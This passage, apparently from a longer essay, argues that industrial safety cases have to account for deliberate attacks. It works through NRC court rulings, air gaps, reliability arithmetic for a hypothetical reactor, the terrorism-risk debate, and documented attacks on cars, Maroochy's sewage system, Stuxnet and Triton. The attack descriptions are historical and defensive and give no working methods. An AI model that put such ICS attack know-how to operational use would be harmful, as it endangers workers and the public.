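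The court rejected all four reasons. On the second, it reasoned that an agency can assess a risk without putting a number on it, and noted that the NRC was already studying terrorist threats to nuclear sites for its own security work. The NRC then assessed an attack on the Diablo Canyon store and concluded that it would have no significant environmental effect. That conclusion is open to doubt, but the NRC had carried out an assessment it had previously called meaningless.

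In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the state wanted the NRC to consider an attack from the air before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant. The Third Circuit openly disagreed with the Ninth, holding that renewing a licence is not a close enough cause of the harm from a terrorist attack, because the terrorists' own act comes in between. It also accepted that the NRC had already looked at sabotage in general terms and found the consequences no worse than those of severe accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* had reached a similar conclusion in 1975.

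The two Third Circuit rulings favour the NRC for different reasons. *Limerick* depended on the lack of a method of risk analysis, so a better method could have changed the result. Better risk analysis would not affect the main ground for *New Jersey*, which was causation.

The causation argument doesn't apply to safety cases. It is about how far an agency is responsible for what other people do, whereas a safety case for the chemical reactor has to show that the vessel will not burst near workers. If an intruder makes the vessel burst, the intruder is to blame, but the claim that it would not burst was still false. The Ninth Circuit's point about assessing a risk without a number applies much better, because safety engineers already assess design errors in software this way.

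### Isolation and unusual equipment

Some owners argue that attackers can't reach their system, or wouldn't know what to do if they did. This was plausible for a plant whose safety system consisted of relays in a locked room. An intruder would have had to pass the guards and understand equipment that existed nowhere else. A 1968 study for the AEC, which Deinken quotes, called sabotage on a scale that could endanger the public "virtually incredible" because a saboteur would need a strong motive, technical skill and a good opportunity all at once.

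Deinken objects that the study considered only a lone saboteur. Members of a group can divide the requirements, so that one knows the plant, another has a pass, and a third has the motive and persuades or pays the other two. Estimates of how hard an attack would be often depend on an unstated threat model, such as the assumption that the attacker acts alone.

Computers and networks have weakened the premise further. The 2015 Chatham House report on nuclear plants found undocumented internet connections, according to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. Some plants linked their business computers to their control systems. Ladkin gives the example of a plant that lets employees log in to the controls only when the staff database shows them on shift. This link gives anyone who breaks into the less protected business network a path to the controls, even though it sounds like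 a security measure. Systems that send operating data to a remote monitoring centre often use two-way protocols, so an intruder may be able to reach them through the same connection.

A network with no connection to any other has an "air gap". Staff still carry things across it, such as USB sticks and software updates, which can contain malware. Bloomfield and colleagues say the air gap is often a myth. They also say owners can no longer assume that a safety system is immune to malware just because its hardware and software are custom-made. Many systems aren't custom-made anyway. Ladkin notes that owners often replace worn-out mechanical and electrical equipment with standard products, which may have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

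The Chatham House findings are over ten years old, and the plants concerned may have fixed many of the problems. But isolation has hardly become more common across industry. The EU Machinery Regulation, for example, treats remote connection as an ordinary feature of machines.

An owner can reply that isolation is still possible for those who take it seriously. One way is to install a data diode, usually a glass fibre with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. Data can leave the plant through it, but nothing can physically come back. It defends well against an intruder on the outside network, but it does not stop an attack carried in on a technician's USB stick.

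But an owner who relies on a data diode has brought attack into the safety case, which now claims that nobody can send commands to the shutdown controller from outside. The owner needs evidence for that claim, such as the diode's design, a search for other connections and a rule about portable devices. Bloomfield and colleagues add that attackers' skills improve while installed equipment stays the same, so equipment may become unacceptable long before it wears out.

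### Secrecy and open review

The AEC also argued that much of the relevant information about enemy attack was classified, and that discussing the rest in public hearings was undesirable. Secrecy conflicts with safety work because a safety case has to be clear enough for a reviewer to find its mistakes, so it shows which components matter most and what happens when they fail. Johnson and Kelly warn that this gives potential attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". A list of the plant's known security flaws would help attackers even more.

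However, a safety case can show attackers how to cause an accident even if it never mentions attack. A safety case for the chemical reactor has to explain that the vessel may burst if the feed stays open and the vents stay shut, and a saboteur can learn this whether or not a later chapter discusses sabotage. If the document is dangerous in the wrong hands, the company should restrict who reads it. Johnson and Kelly themselves conclude that safety engineers need to understand the system's security argument better, because attackers may be reading the safety argument.

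Companies can also divide the material by reader. The main safety case can claim that only four named people can alter the shutdown program, and a restricted annex can hold the test results, including the passwords that testers guessed. The regulator and a few independent reviewers read both. In the Diablo Canyon case, the Ninth Circuit similarly held that the NRC could keep sensitive details from the public but still had to do the analysis.

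This arrangement means that fewer people can look for mistakes in the annex. A company might also classify a finding because it is embarrassing rather than because it would help an attacker. An independent reviewer with full access can limit these problems, though probably not as well as open publication would.

Too much secrecy can also make false alarms harder to answer. In 2013 Hugo Teso told a security conference that he could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone, and demonstrated this on a flight simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a proper safety case covering security would have helped to rebut the claim by showing that the simulation did not match certified flight systems. An airline could not have reassured people by replying only that its security arrangements were confidential.

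### Different skills, different speeds

The last premise is about who should do the work and when. Johnson and Kelly say safety engineers value openness, assume that accidents come from random and unintentional failures, and expect the operator to mean well. Security specialists consider it legitimate to hide information, and they expect intelligent opponents who keep changing their methods. Safety teams also tend to be large and well established, while security teams are small and short of qualified people, so security staff may be unable to attend every safety meeting.

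The difference in speed between security and safety work is just as much of a problem. Several major security patches may come out before one combined analysis of safety and security is finished. If every patch reopened the whole safety case, the engineers would never finish it. If safety engineers tried to judge the patches on their own, they might be overconfident, since people who know little about a subject often fail to notice what they are missing. It seems better to leave security to security specialists and safety to safety engineers.

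Safety and security decisions affect each other. Safety engineers often design a system to stop when it loses a signal, because stopping is usually safe. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this makes it relatively easy to deny people the service, since an attacker only has to interrupt the signal. Security specialists might lock a control panel after three wrong passwords, which keeps out someone guessing but could also keep out a panicking operator while the temperature is rising. If the two teams work entirely apart, they may discover such conflicts only after the equipment is installed, when changes are expensive. The customer may also pay twice for similar work, such as reviewing the same code.

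Johnson and Kelly still propose separate processes for the two professions, with agreed points at which the teams exchange information about risk. At the chemical reactor, the security team might have to tell the safety engineers about any patch that changes the shutdown controller before installing it, but not about patches to the office printers. The safety engineers would tell the security team how quickly the controller has to respond, so that a new encryption feature doesn't slow it down too much.

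Such an arrangement can fail if the teams exchange information too rarely. A yearly meeting does little good when attackers start exploiting a new weakness within days of its discovery. But the speed of attacks is a reason for the safety team to exchange information more often, and it does not justify never asking for it.

### Which premises justify leaving attackers out

The premises about the state, secrecy and skills support delegating at least part of the work on deliberate attack. Each implies that someone is better placed to do it than the safety engineers, whether a security service, a reviewer with access to restricted material or a team of security specialists. None of them justifies leaving the work undone, so a company that has received no evidence from such people cannot use these premises to excuse the omission.

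Only the premises about frequency and isolation could justify leaving out attacks, and only if they were true in a strong enough form. Analysing attacks would be pointless if nothing useful could be known about them, but a company can study who has access to a controller without knowing how often people will abuse it. The analysis would also be unnecessary if no attacker could affect the system, but to show that the system is isolated, a company has to consider how an attacker might get in.

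These two premises are also hard to reconcile. An owner who can show that nobody outside can reach the controller has in effect estimated that a remote attack is very unlikely. If nobody can estimate the likelihood of attack, the owner has no grounds for calling it negligible.

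## Why accident probabilities do not carry over to attacks

An owner who calls attacks negligible is usually comparing them with a calculated accident frequency. For a plant like the chemical reactor, engineers calculate that frequency by multiplying how often the process goes wrong and needs the shutdown (the demand rate) by the chance that the shutdown then fails (the probability of failure on demand).

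### The accident calculation

The reactor figures in this example are invented. Suppose the reactor overheats dangerously once in ten years on average, a demand rate of 0.1 a year, and its shutdown has a single channel (one chain of sensor, controller and valves) that fails on one demand in a hundred. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

The designers can add a second channel able to shut the reactor down by itself. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the vessel bursts once in 100,000 years. This redundancy lets engineers build a very reliable shutdown from fairly ordinary parts.

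In practice, two channels are never quite independent. Both may contain sensors from the same faulty batch, or one technician may set both to the wrong limit. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate channels from one cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines it in terms of "concurrent failures of two or more separate channels". They also quote a nuclear industry definition that includes failures a short time apart. The inclusion is sensible because a fault that stops one channel on Monday and the other on Tuesday is as dangerous as one that stops both at once, if nobody repairs either channel before the reactor overheats.

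Engineers often represent these failures with a beta factor, which is the share of a channel's failures that affect both channels. IEC (2000) provides tables for estimating it in an annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508. If beta is 0.05, then 0.0005 of each channel's 0.01 comes from shared causes and 0.0095 from causes of its own. The chance that the pair fails is therefore

0.0095 × 0.0095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006

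Shared causes account for about 85% of this total but only 5% of each channel's failures. With 0.1 demands a year, the vessel bursts about 0.00006 times a year, or once in 17,000 years.

A simplified formula from exida, a safety consultancy, adds the same two parts but also accounts for the time between tests. If technicians test both channels on the same day, both become more likely to have failed as the next test approaches, which raises the pair's figure slightly, to 0.00062. IEC sets separate failure targets for functions that act only on occasional demand, and either figure would meet the numerical target for safety integrity level 3.

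### Adding an attacker

Suppose that someone tries to burst the vessel on purpose once in a hundred years on average, by overfeeding the reactor and altering the shutdown program in both channels, and that each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success. A successful attempt causes the demand and makes the shutdown fail, so the calculation uses neither the rate of 0.1 demands a year nor the 0.0006 chance that the shutdown fails. The attack adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year.

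This is about 17 times the accidental figure. The vessel now bursts about once in 940 years instead of once in 17,000. Attacks alone cause as many bursts as random failures would with only one channel, so the intruder has in effect cancelled the benefit of the second channel.

More reliable hardware barely reduces the total risk. If the owner makes each channel ten times as reliable and beta stays the same, the figure for accidental bursts drops to about 0.000005 a year, but the total falls by only about 5%. Even if the sensors and valves never failed, attacks would still burst the vessel once in 1,000 years. Adding a third identical channel would also make little difference, because someone who can alter two copies of a program can probably alter three.

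Increasing beta cannot always account for attacks, even though an attack on both channels arguably fits IEC's definition of common-cause failure, which doesn't mention intent. Beta can't exceed 1, at which point the pair fails as often as a single channel, so the formula gives at most 0.001 accidents a year. If attempts came five times as often, attacks would cause 0.005 accidents a year.

Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability is valid only if the shutdown is no more likely to fail when the reactor overheats than at other times. An intruder deliberately breaks this condition by making the shutdown fail when the reactor overheats. Some accidents break it too. For example, a power cut might stop both the cooling pump and the shutdown controller, and good engineers look for such links.

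The owner could ignore attacks only if attempts were very rare. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, one attempt in about 1,700 years would cause as many accidents as chance does. For attacks to add less than a tenth to the accidental figure, attempts would have to come less than once in about 17,000 years.

A plant's owner would find it hard to show from records that attempted attacks are rare. When nobody has observed an event in N years, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on its frequency at about 3/N per year. To show that attempts occur at a rate below about 6 in 100,000 per plant per year, the owner would need around 50,000 plant-years without one, such as 1,000 similar plants for fifty years. The records would have to include failed attempts that nobody noticed at the time, and future attackers would have to behave as attackers had in the past. At least one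 group has already attempted a similar attack, using the Triton malware, which reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

### Attackers choose the route and the moment

Attackers respond to what the owner does. The estimate of 0.01 attempts a year with a 0.1 chance of success does not account for this, because it models an attacker much like a faulty valve that sometimes sticks.

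Suppose an attacker's easiest route to the shutdown program is a remote maintenance connection, with a 0.1 chance of success, and the next easiest is a contractor's laptop, with a 0.08 chance. If the owner removes the connection, the attacker can use the laptop, so the chance of success falls only to 0.08. Accidents are different, because repairing a leaky valve prevents the ones it would have caused and doesn't make the sensors more likely to fail.

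Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Users trying to get past an AI model's safeguards may make ten attempts in a few minutes. At a chemical plant, each failed attempt may alert the staff, so the owner has some control over how many attempts the attacker gets.

The probability of failure on demand is an average over time, which suits demands that come at random, but an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose technicians switch off both channels for eight hours a year to test the valves. A random demand has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of falling in those hours. An intruder who has read the maintenance schedule can overfeed the reactor during those hours without altering the shutdown program.

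Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who checks each day how likely an attack would be to succeed, and attacks only when the chance exceeds a personal threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. An estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds is therefore incomplete unless it accounts for the attacker's patience as well as the defences.

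### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which of the country's many possible targets to protect. Several methods for prioritizing them multiplied three factors: the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the loss if it does (consequence). The reactor's attack figure, 0.01 × 0.1, is threat times vulnerability, with one burst vessel as the consequence, so objections to the formula also apply to that figure.

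Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that using this formula can lead to poor decisions about where to spend money. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities and considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. For example, an engineer who gives a valve a 1% chance of failing is also relying on incomplete knowledge of the valve.

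Brown and Cox answered with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the top-ranked attacks never happen. In another example, an attacker with no idea what will work tries whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking then becomes self-fulfilling, even one from a random number generator.

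A defender could avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret, but secrecy doesn't help in the next example. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Without any defence, a successful attack kills one million people. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or divide the budget between them, reducing the toll of either plan to 200,000. An attacker who wants to succeed should choose B, so concentrating on B seems best.

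But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which still succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating the budget on B now saves 540,000 lives on average, whereas dividing it saves 576,000. The defender's original percentages were correct, but the attacker learned whether B would work before choosing. The advantage of dividing the budget isn't large, and Brown and Cox acknowledge that it can disappear if the attacker's research is less conclusive.

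They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker sometimes finds that neither will work and gives up. This seems to be a mistake, though the main argument doesn't depend on it. On their own figures, research lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead then succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker simply chose B.

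Their last example concerns past data, also invented:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will strengthen the defences against type A, and the attackers will then switch to type B, where each group succeeds almost twice as often.

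Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take into account facts that only the attackers have. They added that one small example is enough to refute a general claim, and cited Cox's earlier finding that correlations between the three factors can reverse the formula's rankings. At the reactor, for example, if attempts come mainly during maintenance, when they are more likely to succeed, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success ignores this correlation and gives too low a figure.

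They also cited evidence about forecasting. In their summary, Philip Tetlock's research found that political experts' probability judgements tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses. In a US military project to predict crises, very simple models that relied largely on whether a conflict was already under way came close to the project's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. But a model that relies only on that information misses the start of every new conflict. A similar model for a plant that nobody has attacked would predict "no attack" every year and be right until the first attack, which it would miss.

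Ezell and colleagues seem to be right that analysts can assign probabilities to an attacker's behaviour. Brown and Cox do so themselves to calculate the figure of 576,000 lives, and they accept that decision trees or game trees can model what an attacker might learn. Their examples count against fixed, separate estimates of threat and vulnerability rather than against probability in general. Because the examples are invented, they also do not show how often the formula misleads people in practice.

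For a safety case, though, Brown and Cox have the stronger argument. A company that uses an attack frequency in its safety case must show that the figure is reliable, and Brown and Cox point out that nobody has shown that the three-factor method does better than chance.

### Measuring effort instead of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) had earlier suggested a way to keep probabilities without predicting when attacks will come. Security ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", graded the safeguards that developers had built in. A higher grade didn't guarantee better resistance to attack. The researchers wanted a measure closer to a reliability figure, which describes how a system performs in use.

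Littlewood and colleagues noted that reliability engineers choose their unit to suit the system. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they may count failures per demand rather than per year, because the number of demands shouldn't affect their opinion of it. For attacks, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort, which can include money, time, skill, practice on a different system or the size of a bribe. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, so years of quiet operation may be weak evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

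In their notation, E is the effort that the next breach will take, and the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

The measure is the probability that the system withstands an attack involving effort e. For the chemical reactor, a claim might be that two specialists with a contractor's password have a 10% chance of altering the shutdown program within twenty working days. This is much more meaningful than the bare 0.1 in the calculation, because readers can ask whether attackers have twenty days or sixty. Predicting accidents per year would also require knowing how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues set that question aside because it is hard to answer and the answer depends heavily on the system's surroundings.

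Effort is also difficult to measure. Reliability work often assumes that a system's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already run, but an attacker learns from failure. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but after 900 different wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 100 chance. The failed guesses also have value because the attacker could sell the list of wrong passwords to someone else.

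Attackers also abandon methods that don't work and invent ones that nobody had considered. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed "operational profile" (a stable pattern of inputs over time) of reliability work. Test results for a shutdown valve are useful because future demands will probably resemble past ones, but testing a password system is less useful if the next attacker bribes the administrator. An attacker who succeeds once may also be able to repeat the attack many times with little effort, so breaches can come in clusters.

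They also saw, 18 years before Brown and Cox, that owners and attackers will assign different probabilities to the same breach. An owner who knows the system may still not know what the attacker will try. The attacker knows that, but not whether it will work. The researchers thought probability could still be useful if it expressed a particular person's beliefs, and left it to experiments to show how far this approach would work.

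They recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because researchers would have to observe enough breaches to study. This is a serious limitation for chemical plants, where one breach of the shutdown system could kill people. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two follow-up experiments on measuring attackers' effort and rewards. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, mapped a large real system's weaknesses as a graph of privileges and calculated how hard it would be for an attacker to exploit them. Both lines of work concern what attackers can do to a system and do not show how often attackers will try.

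### What engineers can still calculate

The accident figure is still useful if the safety case states what it excludes, for example "0.00006 accidents a year, excluding deliberate interference". Engineers can also calculate how many minutes the operators have to respond if the feed stays open for any reason, and ask testers to record how long breaking into the shutdown controller takes.

Analysts can also count attacks across a whole country. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes an estimate that terrorist deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. This implies an actual risk of about 1 in 3.5 million per person per year. The figure may help a government set its budget, but it reflects the defences already in place, and an owner can't use it to determine whether anyone is planning to attack a particular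 plant.

An owner can often make a good decision without an estimate of attack frequency. Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In another approach, from Cox's 2008 paper as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

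Suppose the reactor's owner can afford only one improvement. The owner could make both channels ten times as reliable, or replace the second channel with a spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no program for an intruder to alter. Assume that the valve also fails on one demand in a hundred, and never from the same cause as the remaining channel.

Counting accidental failures alone, the better channels are safer, with about 0.000005 accidents a year against 0.00001 with the valve. But with the valve, an intruder who has disabled the remaining channel causes an accident only if the valve also fails, so attacks add 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year. This brings the total to 0.00002 a year, about a fiftieth of the total with the better channels.

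The valve remains the better choice unless attempts come less than once in about 20,000 years, so the owner doesn't need to know whether to expect one attempt in a century or one in a thousand years. The comparison would change if an intruder could drive the reaction faster than the valve can release the pressure. Engineers can work out whether that is possible from the chemistry and the size of the valve.

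## Attacks on cars and industrial plants

The intruder who alters both channels of the reactor's shutdown is hypothetical, but researchers have done similar things to cars, and attackers have done them to sewage pumps, uranium centrifuges and the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Most of these cases contradict a particular assumption in the older safety arguments.

### Commands from inside the car

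A modern car has dozens of small computers, called control units, for the engine, brakes, locks and lights. They exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). The network copes well with electrical noise and broken units, but a unit that receives a correctly formed message generally can't check who sent it. A safety analysis that considers only faults therefore leaves out the possibility that someone connects their own device to the network and sends messages from it.

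Koscher and colleagues tested that assumption in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). The researchers, from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, plugged into a production car's internal network and sent their own messages. They could make the speedometer display a false speed, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. They tested the moving car on a closed runway.

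Critics replied that the researchers had to get into the car first, and that anyone who can do that can also cut the brake lines. The researchers later accepted this criticism as fair. But a mechanic can see a cut brake line, and the team showed that malicious software could erase itself after a crash, which might lead an investigator to blame the driver.

### Reaching the car from a distance

The two universities answered the criticism in 2011 with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, in which Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to take over a moderately priced sedan without direct access to it. They considered access through an intermediary (such as a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, or a CD that the owner plays), short-range radio such as Bluetooth, and the mobile phone connection that many cars use for crash reporting. They found a working method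 of each kind, all of which gave them control of the car's systems.

The phone connection matters most to a safety argument because it lets one attacker affect many cars from anywhere. Checkoway and colleagues made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to a single command, which only sounded a chime, for safety. Someone who calculates accident risk one car at a time would not normally expect two distant cars to go wrong in the same second.

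Nearly all the weaknesses arose where code from one organisation met code from another. For example, the researchers found no flaw in a bought-in modem program, but the code that called it violated the program's assumptions. Carmakers often had no access to the source code of the units they bought. Each supplier tested its own unit against a specification, and carmakers had difficulty finding weaknesses that appeared only when the units were combined. A safety case made up of the suppliers' separate test results would not cover those weaknesses either.

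Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this kind on cars. They called a scenario in which many cars lose their brakes at once "highly speculative", and thought theft and eavesdropping more plausible. They withheld the name of the car and the details of their methods, so other researchers could not easily check how far the findings applied to other models.

### The Jeep Cherokee

By 2013 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius from inside the car. Toyota responded that it believed its systems were "robust and secure" and that the whole industry was concentrating on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) then described a wireless attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

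They had chosen the Jeep after comparing the electronics of many models. It had many possible points of entry, a simple internal layout and plenty of computer-controlled driving features, and they could afford one. Because they were looking for a promising target, their success is weak evidence of how vulnerable the average car is.

In the best-known demonstration, researchers took over a Jeep from miles away while a Wired journalist drove it on a highway (Fortune, 2015). They got in through the radio, which connected to both of the Jeep's internal networks. They could reach the radio over the mobile network from anywhere in the United States, without altering or touching the car.

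Fortune quoted the journalist as saying that the pair could send commands to the steering, brakes and transmission. This was true, but it could lead a reader to imagine a car losing its brakes at 70 miles an hour. Valasek and Miller explain that to disable the brakes or turn the wheel they needed diagnostic commands, which are meant for mechanics and which most control units ignore above 5 to 10 miles an hour. They did not rule out that an attacker could get round the limit, and a car without brakes can hurt someone even at walking pace.

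The Jeep's fault protection partly hindered the researchers. In the Prius, they could apply the brakes by sending more messages than the real collision-prevention system, because the brake unit followed whichever message it received more often. The Jeep's brake unit instead detected the conflicting messages and turned collision prevention off. This is probably the right response to a random fault, since unnecessary emergency braking is dangerous, but it also lets an intruder switch off a safety function by sending messages that contradict it.

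Driver assistance also gives intruders more to control. Commands sent over the network could turn the wheel only because functions such as automatic parking need the steering to accept commands from a computer. Valasek and Miller still believed that such features make driving safer, and their results don't contradict this. A safety case for automatic parking also has to consider who else might use the same commands.

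### A security weakness handled as a safety recall

Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the first weakness in October 2014, and in May 2015 they reported that an attacker could reach it over the mobile network. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired published its article, and announced a safety recall on 23 July.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), an updated version of a notice that Fiat Chrysler's American arm, FCA US, had to file, covers 1,416,903 vehicles. In the report, the company states that it has not determined that the weakness is a "Defect" in the legal sense, but is running a safety recall anyway to protect its customers. In its letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, however, the company says it has decided that a safety-related defect exists. The company may not have changed its mind, because US rules prescribe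 much of the wording of such letters.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry the day after the recall announcement. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) repeats the company's reasoning that someone who manipulated the controls could expose people in or near the car to a risk of injury. NHTSA had no crashes or injuries to report, only the researchers' demonstration and their paper. The regulator and the manufacturer therefore applied the ordinary safety process to a deliberate cause without knowing how often attacks would occur. This is probably the clearest precedent for starting safety work before anyone has estimated a frequency.

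The recall notice also shows that paperwork designed for accidents fits attacks poorly. The form has a field for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect, where FCA US entered 1% without explaining the figure. A badly cast part might affect one car in a hundred, but a software weakness is present in every car that runs the software, whether or not anyone exploits it.

FCA US also wrote that an attacker needed "extensive technical knowledge", a long time to write code, and physical access to "a subject vehicle". This and the researchers' claim that they never had to touch the car can both be true, because attackers need one car to study but can then attack other people's cars without touching them. Someone who reads the notice quickly might wrongly conclude that keeping attackers away from their own car is enough to protect it.

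The fastest remedy came from the mobile carrier, Sprint, which blocked the long-range connection on 22 July by the company's account, or 24 July by the researchers'. According to FCA US, this left only short-range access, within about 30 metres, to the cars of the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. Updating the cars took much longer, so for nine months the safety of a large share of them depended partly on Sprint's block. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows about 75% of the cars remedied by April 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017.

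According to Claims Journal (2016), NHTSA found that Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley had received similar radios from the same supplier but that their cars had safeguards against the weakness.

Newer cars have had similar problems. In 2025 the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could take over a 2020 Nissan Leaf through its infotainment system and turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. The model predates the current cybersecurity rules for cars. Like the Jeep attack, this was a demonstration by skilled people with plenty of time, and no criminal is publicly known to have used it.

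### A former contractor at Maroochy

Safety cases often count the people who install and maintain a system among its protections. Vitek Boden worked for the company that installed radio-controlled equipment at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. After he left the company, the council rejected his job application.

Abrams and Weiss recount what followed in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008). Between February and April 2000, Boden sent radio commands to the sewage equipment at least 46 times. He had a laptop, a radio and the right software, and he knew how the stations worked. He was no longer authorized to use the system, but the stations accepted his commands as they would an employee's.

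Boden stopped pumps when they should have been running and prevented alarms from reaching the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Fish and other marine life died, but there are no known injuries to people. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

The engineers had first looked for faults in the newly installed equipment, and they concluded that a person was causing the trouble only after they recorded the radio traffic. If Boden had stopped after the first week, the council might have blamed the new equipment, and a later analyst would have counted his commands as equipment failures. Failure statistics can therefore include attacks that nobody recognised.

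In a similar case in 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices for immobilising them when customers fell behind on payments. The cars wouldn't start, which is much less dangerous than stopping on a motorway, but a real attacker had interfered with a driving function without any of the skill that the university researchers needed.

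Neither case shows how common such people are, but both show that a threat model should still include someone after their employment ends.

### Stuxnet and the isolated plant

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they had no connection to the internet. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, of the security company Symantec, explained in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that it could spread on removable drives, and traced the infections they studied to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Contractors or employees probably carried it into the plant without knowing.

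Stuxnet altered the programs of industrial controllers. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two forms of the attack. The earlier one raised the pressure inside the centrifuges by interfering with their protection system, and the later one changed their speed. During the pressure attack, the malware replayed recordings of normal sensor readings, so the plant appeared healthy to the operators and the monitoring software.

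This matches the worst of the reactor examples, in which an intruder creates the hazard, disables the protection and hides both. An accident could combine all three only through an extraordinary coincidence.

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. They inferred this from the number that inspectors saw the plant remove, though Iranian centrifuges of that type often broke even without an attack. There are no confirmed injuries. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged responsibility.

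Isolating a system still protects it from some attackers. The Stuxnet attackers seem to have spent years and a great deal of money, which a dismissed technician could not have done. But an owner who says "the system is not connected to anything" has ruled out only the attackers who rely on a connection.

### Triton and the independence of the safety system

The accident calculation for the reactor relied on the safety instrumented system being independent of the ordinary controls.

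In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and installed Triton, malware that could change the controllers' programs. Each controller, made by Schneider Electric, has three processors that run the same program and compare their results. If one processor fails, the other two outvote it. FireEye, the security company that first described the malware in detail, reported that a check between the processors failed during the attack and that the controllers then shut the process down safely.

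The redundancy protected the plant, although partly by luck. Comparing the three processors detects only differences between them, so it would miss a harmful program that all three ran correctly. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers caused the shutdown by mistake while developing a way to do physical damage. The controllers also had a key switch that should have blocked changes to the program, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

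The plant had already shut down two months earlier. Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the investigation, later said that specialists examined the equipment after that shutdown and blamed a mechanical fault. As at Maroochy, people who expected a fault mistook an attack for one. The operators restarted the plant with the attackers still in the network.

No one was hurt in the Triton attack. In 2022 the US Department of Justice made public an indictment of a Russian who worked at a research institute of Russia's defence ministry. He has not stood trial, so no court has tested the accusation. Triton shows that an outsider can reach a separate safety system, but there is no public evidence that the attackers ever drove the process towards a dangerous state while the protection was out of action.

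### Polish energy sites in December 2025

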